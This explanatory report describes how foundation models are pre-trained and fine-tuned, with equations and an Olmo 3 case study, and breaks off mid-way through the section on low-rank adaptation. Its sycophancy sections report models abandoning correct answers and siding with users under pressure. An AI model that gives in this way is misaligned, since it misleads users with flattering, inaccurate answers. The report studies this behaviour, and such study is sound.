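# How pre-training, self-supervised learning and fine-tuning produce foundation models, and why their learned properties are hard to isolate

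## What a foundation model is and how it is made

A foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once on a large and varied body of data, and that they or other people then adapt to many uses. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are some models of images, speech and proteins. The same model may help draft contracts in one product and tutor schoolchildren in another, and both products will carry whatever properties it acquired in training, including unwanted ones. When one of these products behaves in an unwanted way, its makers would like to know what in the model's making caused it, and whether they can change that without changing anything else. How far they can do so depends on how training works.

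### Weights, loss and activations

Suppose a language model has to continue the words "The capital of Australia is". It processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms them by simple arithmetic. The lists that a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, such as 0.5 for "Sydney" and 0.2 for "Canberra".

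The *weights* are the numbers that the layers multiply their inputs by, and a modern language model has billions of them. They hold what the model has learned. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

Training starts from random weights and corrects them gradually. The *loss* measures how bad a prediction was. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.2 for "Canberra" gives a loss of 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.1. To correct the weights by *gradient descent*, software calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2, and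 with a step size of 0.01 the weight goes down by 0.02.

After the step, "Canberra" is slightly more probable. But the step changed nearly all the weights, and most of them are also used for other sentences. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. For the version with 7 billion weights, each step averaged over about 4 million tokens, and the first stage of training used 5.93 trillion tokens. That makes well over a million steps, none of which stores the fact about Canberra in a separate place.

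### From transfer learning to "foundation models"

Transfer learning means training a network on one task and then using it for another, and it predates large language models. Computer-vision researchers practised it through the 2010s. They trained a network to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and then trained it further on the task they cared about, such as recognising activities. The first round of training is called *pre-training* and the second *fine-tuning*. The need for labels limited this approach because a person had to supply each one.

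*Self-supervised learning* doesn't need hand-labelled data, because the answers come from the data itself. If a word in a sentence is hidden, for example, that word is the answer. In 2018 two language models combined self-supervised pre-training with fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next word from the words before it, while Google's BERT learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, as in "I like ___ sprouts". The developers then fine-tuned each pre-trained network on a smaller labelled set for each task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes BERT as a sociological turning point. Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one subfield of language processing among several; afterwards the rest of the field built on it. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with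 its predecessor's 1.5 billion. It could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, without fine-tuning, an ability that nobody had specifically trained it for or expected.

Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford, coined the term "foundation model". They defined it as a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition is based on the role a model plays, so it isn't limited to language models or to any particular network design. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang recall weeks of debate over the name, including a tournament between candidates. The group rejected "pretrained model" because it suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pre-training. They also considered "base model", which has since acquired a narrower meaning. This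 report uses it in that narrower sense, for a model before its developers make it into an assistant or specialise it.

The Stanford report described foundation models in terms of emergence and homogenisation. *Emergence* means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In early machine learning, programmers chose which features of the data mattered, and the system learned from examples only how to combine them. In deep learning the features emerged as well, and in GPT-3 so did a way of taking instructions. *Homogenisation* means that more and more applications share the same underlying methods or models. At first they shared a learning algorithm, later a network design, and by 2021 the trained model itself.

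Bommasani and colleagues argued that homogenisation and emergence are a risky combination, because every adapted model inherits the flaws of its foundation model, and nobody can list those flaws in advance when nobody built the behaviour explicitly. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, agreed that these were the right two themes but thought the report had not followed them through to their consequences, one being that the character of machine-learning systems can change quickly.

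### The stages of training today

Fine-tuning has grown from one step in 2018 to a sequence of steps, most of which the original developer carries out before anyone else works on the model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-standard order: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training. Mid-training and reinforcement learning are common additions. Olmo 3 went through all five stages. The amounts below, from Ettinger and colleagues, are for its 7-billion-weight "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

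| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Amount for Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, scientific papers, code, encyclopedic text | A model that continues text | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, mathematics, code, questions with answers | A base model with stronger skills | 100 billion tokens |
| Mid-training, long-context part | Long documents mixed with the data of the previous row | A base model that takes in 65,536 tokens at once, up from 8,192 | 50 billion tokens |
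| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | An assistant that answers in the intended form | About 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers to one prompt, one better and one worse | An assistant whose answers lean towards the better kind | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, and a way to score the model's own answers | The finished model | 104,869 prompts |
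| Deployment | Instructions, users' messages, results from tools | Answers and actions, with the weights unchanged | – |

A model fresh from pre-training is not yet good at conversation. It may answer a question or respond by writing more questions, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out many of these extra questions when they tested base models. Mid-training keeps the same prediction objective but changes the data. It raised Olmo 3 7B's score on a group of mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8, using less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training.

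The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. According to Ettinger and colleagues' breakdown, about 14 billion of Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens were instructions with answers or worked-out reasoning, which one would expect in fine-tuning. The "base" model has therefore already seen a fair amount of assistant-like text.

Much of the later training data came from other AI models. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo developers took many of the example answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese reasoning models. For preference training, they used answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as the better examples and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the worse ones. Alibaba has not published what it trained the Qwen3 models on, so even a model as well documented as Olmo depends partly on undocumented training.

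In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program scores math answers by comparing them with the known solution and scores code by running it against tests. Another model grades open-ended replies.

Developers call everything from supervised fine-tuning onwards post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training total. Post-training takes up a larger share of the training time. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 47 days to reach the end of base training and about nine more for post-training, and the developers later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of machines. Neither token counts nor training time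 measures how much of the final behaviour a stage accounts for.

The training sequence also branches. Ai2's public announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes three paths from one base model: Think; Instruct, which gives short, direct answers and can call outside software; and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. At deployment, without further training, an operator adds a *system prompt*, which gives the model standing instructions, and tools such as a search engine, whose results become part of its input. These change the model's activations but not its weights.

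This much detail about Olmo 3 is available because Ai2 released the data, the code and a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, from each major stage. The companies behind the leading commercial models release none of these, so researchers who study how learned properties arise work mostly on small open models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, announced five more base models with intermediate checkpoints, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Findings from such models may not carry over to systems many times their size.

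### Three senses of "isolate"

Isolating a learned property means tying it to one part of the model's training history, one part of its network, or one of its uses, so that developers can change it without changing the rest. People who talk about isolating a behaviour often mean only one of these, and a behaviour that can be isolated in one sense may not be in another.

A chatbot shows what researchers call *sycophancy* if it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologises and agrees when the user objects that it's Sydney.

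One way to explain a model's sycophancy is to find which training stage or data produced it. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models, including Olmo 3 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Preference training is usually the suspected cause, on the theory that human raters like an assistant that agrees with them.

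Blank, Ying and colleagues got a different result for Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They challenged the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. When they trained on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the weaker model's answers counted as the better ones, it was 0.6%. This is strong evidence that preference training is a cause of sycophancy on this test. On the nearest equivalent in Yang's study, where the objections escalate through four steps, Olmo 3 7B gave way 60.5% of the time before preference training and 63.8% after it. Which stage made the model sycophantic therefore depends on the test used.

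Identifying the training stage did not reveal which data caused the behaviour, either. Blank and colleagues searched the preference set and found only 11 conversations, 0.004% of the total, in which a user corrects a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports follow-up experiments in which removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

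To locate sycophancy in a finished network, researchers often look at *attention heads*, units inside a layer that carry information from one token's position to another's. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a small set of early heads that carry the user's stated opinion, such as "it's Sydney", towards the answer. Switching them off cut sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. Bare pushback such as "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, worked through a different set of heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found the clearest signal of sycophancy in a few heads in the middle layers, with a more diffuse trace elsewhere.

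So the behaviour has something like several locations, depending on how the user applies the pressure. But finding them doesn't show which stage of training produced the behaviour, because switching off a head has the same effect whether pre-training or preference training gave it its role.

The same weights can produce very different behaviour from one application to the next. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the finished version of Tülu 3 8B, another open model from Ai2, abandoned correct answers under pressure in 45.7% of cases. When it had to choose between two positions, it sided with the user's stated opinion in 93.5% of cases (answering at random would give about half), and it scored 74.0% on a test of flattering or evasive personal advice. The wording of a challenge also matters. "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake" can overturn an answer that survives a milder objection, so Blank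 and colleagues tried 11 different challenges.

The operator of a homework-help product might address this in the system prompt by telling the model to keep a correct answer unless the pupil offers a reason to change it. If that works, the operator has isolated the behaviour in use, without learning which training data produced it or which attention heads carry it. The weights don't change, so another company that builds on the same model without such an instruction starts with the original tendency.

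## How self-supervised pre-training works

Most of what a language model learns in pre-training comes from a single exercise: guessing the next token of a text.

### Predicting the next token

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "She filled the kettle and made some tea". At the position after "some", the model takes in the words so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 100,000 entries or more. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

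$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a vocabulary has only four tokens, "tea", "coffee", "toast" and "soup", and the model gives them equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. If the text continues with "tea", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. This measure is called the *cross-entropy loss*.

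The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the true token, "tea", is its probability minus 1, here −0.75. The slope for each other token's score is that token's probability, here 0.25. Gradient descent moves each score against its slope. With a step size of 1.1, the score of "tea" rises by about 0.8 and the other three fall by about 0.3. This raises the probability of "tea" to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.69.

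In a real model, the software works backwards from these slopes through the layers to find the slope for each weight. The steps are far smaller than in the example, since a step that suited this sentence perfectly would spoil the predictions for others. The model also makes a prediction at every position of the text in one pass, and training lowers the average over all $T$ positions, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$:

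$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A sentence often has more than one reasonable continuation. If similar sentences continue with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. An overconfident model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states more generally that with enough data, a flexible enough network and effective optimisation, the predictions should converge on the true distribution. Even then the loss stays above zero, because the earlier words don't determine whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.

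### Other self-supervised objectives

BERT's fill-in-the-blank objective is called *masked-token prediction*. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the text with those positions blanked out, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M})$$

*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a current model of this kind, built for classifying and searching text. BERT's developers hid 15% of the tokens. Park and colleagues found that hiding only about 5% gave better classification, while hiding half gave better search, so even this one setting affects which tasks a model does well.

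Masked-token training rewards a model for using the whole context, but gives it no practice in continuing a text from left to right. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents the Ettin models, which come in pairs, one trained on masked tokens and the other on next-token prediction. *NeoMME* (2026) describes the pairs as matched in shape, data order and training recipe. The masked models did better at classification and search, and the next-token models did better at generating text. At 400 million weights, the masked model scored 48.2 for generation and the next-token model 53.1. After a subsequent round of next-token training, the masked model reached only 49.1.

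*Contrastive learning* trains on matching pairs, such as an image and its caption. One network turns image $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$, and another turns caption $i$ into a list $t_i$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the InfoNCE loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from closer ones. The calculation is the same as in the tea example, except that the model has to pick the right caption out of $B$ captions instead of the right token. OpenAI's CLIP made this approach popular. Google's SigLIP 2 is a current successor, and versions of it hold the first nine places in a ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). SigLIP 2 predicts whether each image and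 caption match instead of choosing among $B$ captions, as *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) explains.

A contrastive model can ignore whatever doesn't help it distinguish the captions in a batch. Few batches contain both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", so detecting a dog, a cat and chasing is usually enough. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), training with SigLIP's loss alone produces a "bag of words" model, which records which things are present but not how they relate.

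*Masked-image reconstruction* carries BERT's idea over to pictures. The software cuts an image into small square patches and hides most of them, and the network fills in the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted patch $\hat{x}_i$ and the true one:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

Meta's Pixio is a current example. Yang, Li and colleagues trained it on 2 billion images from the web (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025). They hid four-by-four blocks of patches, because a network can fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbours. To fill in a larger gap, it must account for shape, lighting and materials. In one case, Pixio correctly drew a person's reflection. Fu, Tan and colleagues describe such models as spatially faithful but comparatively weak at recognising what a picture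 shows without further training (*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, 2026).

In *self-distillation*, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, and one copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher. Each outputs a set of probabilities over categories that emerge during training, and the loss is again a cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_k \log p^{\text{student}}_k$$

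The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two could agree by giving the same answer for every photograph, so developers adjust the teacher's outputs to prevent this. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained this way at Meta. Training rewards the student for picking up what the crops have in common, such as the fact that both show a dog, and rewards it less for recording exactly where the ears are. In long training runs with large models, this local detail got worse, and the developers had to add a separate training phase to restore it. Pixio estimated distances in indoor photographs more accurately than a larger DINOv3 model, with a typical error of 0.27 metres against 0.32.

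### Why prediction leads to general abilities

People write about nearly everything, and predicting the next token of their text can require the same knowledge they used to write it. A model needs some grammar to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and it needs a fact to finish "The capital of Australia is". It needs a procedure to complete "17 × 24 =", since most such multiplications appear too rarely to memorise.

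A language model also predicts text better when it can infer who is writing. An angry hotel review and the hotel's own brochure describe the same room in different words, so recognizing which one it is reading from the first lines helps the model predict the rest. Pre-training therefore teaches the model to imitate many characters, including their opinions and mistakes. Factual accuracy lowers the model's loss only to the extent that the writers were accurate. If people who write casual posts often believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model lowers its loss by predicting "Sydney" in casual posts.

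Training a model to predict one token at a time can teach it more than local patterns, because the right next word can depend on something much earlier in the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where a model that uses only the last few words misses the setting and might continue with a three-course menu. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a result about long-range structure for recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. They showed that, for any number $k$, a large enough network that has minimised the next-token loss produces stretches of $k$ tokens that no checking program of limited size can tell from real ones. The network size needed does not depend on the length of the document.

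The proof applies to a fully optimised network, but in practice training can settle on a shortcut. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) analyses a task in which a model must name two siblings and then their parent. The best approach is to choose the parent first, without writing it down, and then choose two of that parent's children. But during training the model sees both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it learns to infer the parent from them. It then has to learn separately which children are siblings. For a parent with ten children, that means learning 45 pairs instead of ten parent-child links. The model can still learn the task, but it needs far more data.

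### One loss and one set of weights

Pre-training data mix web pages, code, papers and much else. If $w$ is the share of each kind of text, the loss that training lowers is a weighted average:

$$L = w_{\text{web}}L_{\text{web}} + w_{\text{code}}L_{\text{code}} + w_{\text{papers}}L_{\text{papers}} + \dots$$

The gradient is the same weighted average of the separate gradients, and it updates one shared set of weights. Training can make predictions for jokes slightly worse if the same update improves predictions for code enough to lower the total loss. No term in the loss formula reserves some weights for code or keeps a fact apart from the tone of the pages that contained it. Any arrangement of the weights that gives the same predictions has the same loss, including one in which many features overlap.

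Developers therefore often discover only after training where in a network the useful features are. Yang and colleagues, who developed Pixio, examined an earlier masked-image model with 32 layers and found the most useful general features around layer 20. They suspect that the later layers had taken over some of the work of reconstructing pixels because the decoder, the part of the network meant for that work, was too small. A larger decoder improved the features considerably.

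Park and colleagues wanted UltraBERT to be good at both classification and search, so they trained it on a mix of text with 5% of the tokens hidden and text with 50% hidden. With one output layer for both, the model scored 88.9 on a set of language-understanding tests and 44.7 on search. With a separate output layer for each masking rate, it scored 89.4 and 45.1, almost as good as two specialised models. The differences are small, but they fit the researchers' guess that the two kinds of example were pulling the shared layer in different directions. The developers designed this separation, and it covered only the last layer.

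### Scaling laws

The loss says little about how a network stores what it learns, but its overall size is remarkably predictable. Larger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, and a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 2022 DeepMind model, describes by how much:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and tokens, because text is partly unpredictable, as in the example of the tea and the coffee. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Researchers estimate $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting the formula to many small training runs. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term. *How Well Do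 Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) fits the same formula to models of chemistry.

Developers use the law to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives the usual estimate that training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, or roughly $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ for Olmo 3 7B. For a fixed number of operations, loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per weight. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 850 tokens per weight, which takes more computation than the law recommends for a model of its size but gives a better model that is still small and needs little computation to run. The law also assumes that each piece of text is used only once, so developers need to adjust it when they run short of data and repeat some.

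The average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns to predict most individual tokens in steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in particular sentences across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. For a typical token, the loss stayed high for a while, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the midpoint of the drop its learning time. Many tokens had early learning times, and progressively fewer had late ones. Adding up all the drops closely reproduced the smooth curve of the scaling law.

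A lower loss also doesn't always mean better performance. Park and colleagues trained masked-token models on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. The loss kept falling, but scores on classification and search had stopped improving by 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Next-token models kept improving. For those models, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average benchmark scores from differently trained models fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss. But an average over many questions doesn't show when a model will acquire a particular ability, which developers often want to know.

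### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending the trend from smaller models. Their examples included tasks on which models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

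Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score answers, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 produces a correct answer about 0.1% of the time. That rate rises to 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.98. The score seems to jump even though the chance of getting each token right has risen steadily. With a smoother measure, such as the probability given to the correct answer, many of the reported jumps disappear.

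There is good evidence that smoother measures make abilities easier to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a project that compared 25 training datasets. With measures based on probabilities, experiments using 0.01% of the final computation made the results of five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable.

Even ordinary accuracy can follow a simple law. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights at Apple and fitted

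$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled to allow for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and $C$ is the amount of computation. They predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than the ones they had fitted, and on twelve benchmarks were wrong by an average of about two percentage points. But they fitted the law only to models that scored at least five points above chance. It is therefore a law about how an ability grows once a model has some of it, and Wei and colleagues were mostly interested in when it first appears. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also mentions a study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

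Several recent experiments show that some jumps remain when researchers use a smooth measure, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. In one test, the researchers gave the model a sequence followed by most of the same sequence again, and it had to predict the next token. The probability it gave to the right token, a smooth measure, stayed close to zero for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models jumped earlier on average, but runs of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights jumped at quite different times, and some of the smallest models never did.

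Baherwani and colleagues also identified what had changed by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. This is strong evidence that the network changed abruptly, though only in models with at most 410 million weights and on very simple tasks. The result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' observation that separate runs learned the same tokens at similar times. However, Wang's team followed ordinary tokens in a 1.5-billion-weight model, and abilities that need several attention heads to work together may depend more on chance.

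Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the models split into two distinct groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct when the researchers measured the loss instead of exact answers. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, which is all that most can afford, may therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success have improved only a little.

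They found the same split in a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They replaced its last layers with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero, and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference depended largely on whether a copy had learned to answer with one of the listed letters, so this experiment is better evidence that models learn a format suddenly than that they learn knowledge suddenly.

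An ability may also disappear again. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B a few simple arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that calculates will answer 8, while one that continues the pattern will answer 4. The model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The training loss and the scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so the scoring method doesn't explain them. They suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited room in the network, and that the text the model has recently seen determines which prevails. They chose these questions to make the two methods give different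 answers, so answers to most everyday questions should vary much less.

Scoring therefore explains some sudden abilities but not all of them, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes the same. A developer can forecast a planned model's loss well, and its average benchmark scores fairly well, without knowing whether the model will have a given ability or keep it until the end of training.

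The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, taken after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, because the first had done well on their tests and the second badly. They fine-tuned both on the same mathematics data. On a separate test of difficult science questions, the earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

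## How fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pre-trained weights. The developer supplies new data and sometimes a new loss, and may let only some of the weights change. Because the result depends on the starting weights, two Olmo 3 checkpoints could receive the same mathematics data and end up with different scores.

### Three ways to fine-tune

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the next-token loss of pre-training, but the software usually counts only the tokens of the example answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the loss is

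$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

When a model is fine-tuned on the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "It's Canberra", it processes the question but isn't corrected for failing to predict it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out that a chat model may therefore be unable to write the user's side of a conversation. However, the tendency to continue any text, learned in pre-training, can survive. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, only the marker that opens a document, it produced text much like pre-training data, including the start of an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

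A common method of preference training is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Its loss for one pair of answers is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, $p$ is the model in training and $p_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before preference training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses $\beta$. At the start $p$ and $p_0$ are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

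DPO compares whole answers, and its formula doesn't specify which quality made one better. If the better answers also happen to be longer or more agreeable, the model can learn those traits too. This may be how preference training made Olmo 3 more sycophantic, even though hardly any of the pairs contained a user correcting a fact.

When a program checks the model's answers, as in mathematics and coding, developers call the method reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the software compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average for its group of $G$ attempts:

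$$A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Suppose the model tries 17 × 24 eight times and gets the correct answer, 408, twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's *advantage* $A_i$ is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

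Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, give the quantity that training maximises:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\bigr)$$

In this formula, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct attempt beyond 1.2 times its original value brings no further gain. This keeps a single batch of attempts from changing the model too much. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

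### Holding the model near its starting point

A reward for correct arithmetic takes no account of grammar or manners, so training could damage them without lowering the score. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

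It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model favours answers that were improbable before. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the best possible solution, where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

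Suppose the starting model answers "Canberra" 20% of the time, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the best compromise between the reward and the penalty is to answer "Canberra" 40% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the figure is 99.98%.

The solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a rewarded answer can become at most about 22,000 times as likely, so an answer that the starting model would give once in a trillion attempts stays very rare. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. DPO comes from rearranging the same solution, so $\beta$ and $p_0$ have the same roles in it, but the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

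### Which weights change

*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight. A developer can also *freeze* some layers so that they keep computing what they did before. *Linear probing* freezes every layer except the last. This protects what the network has learned, but the last layer can only recombine what the frozen layers already compute.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

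$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

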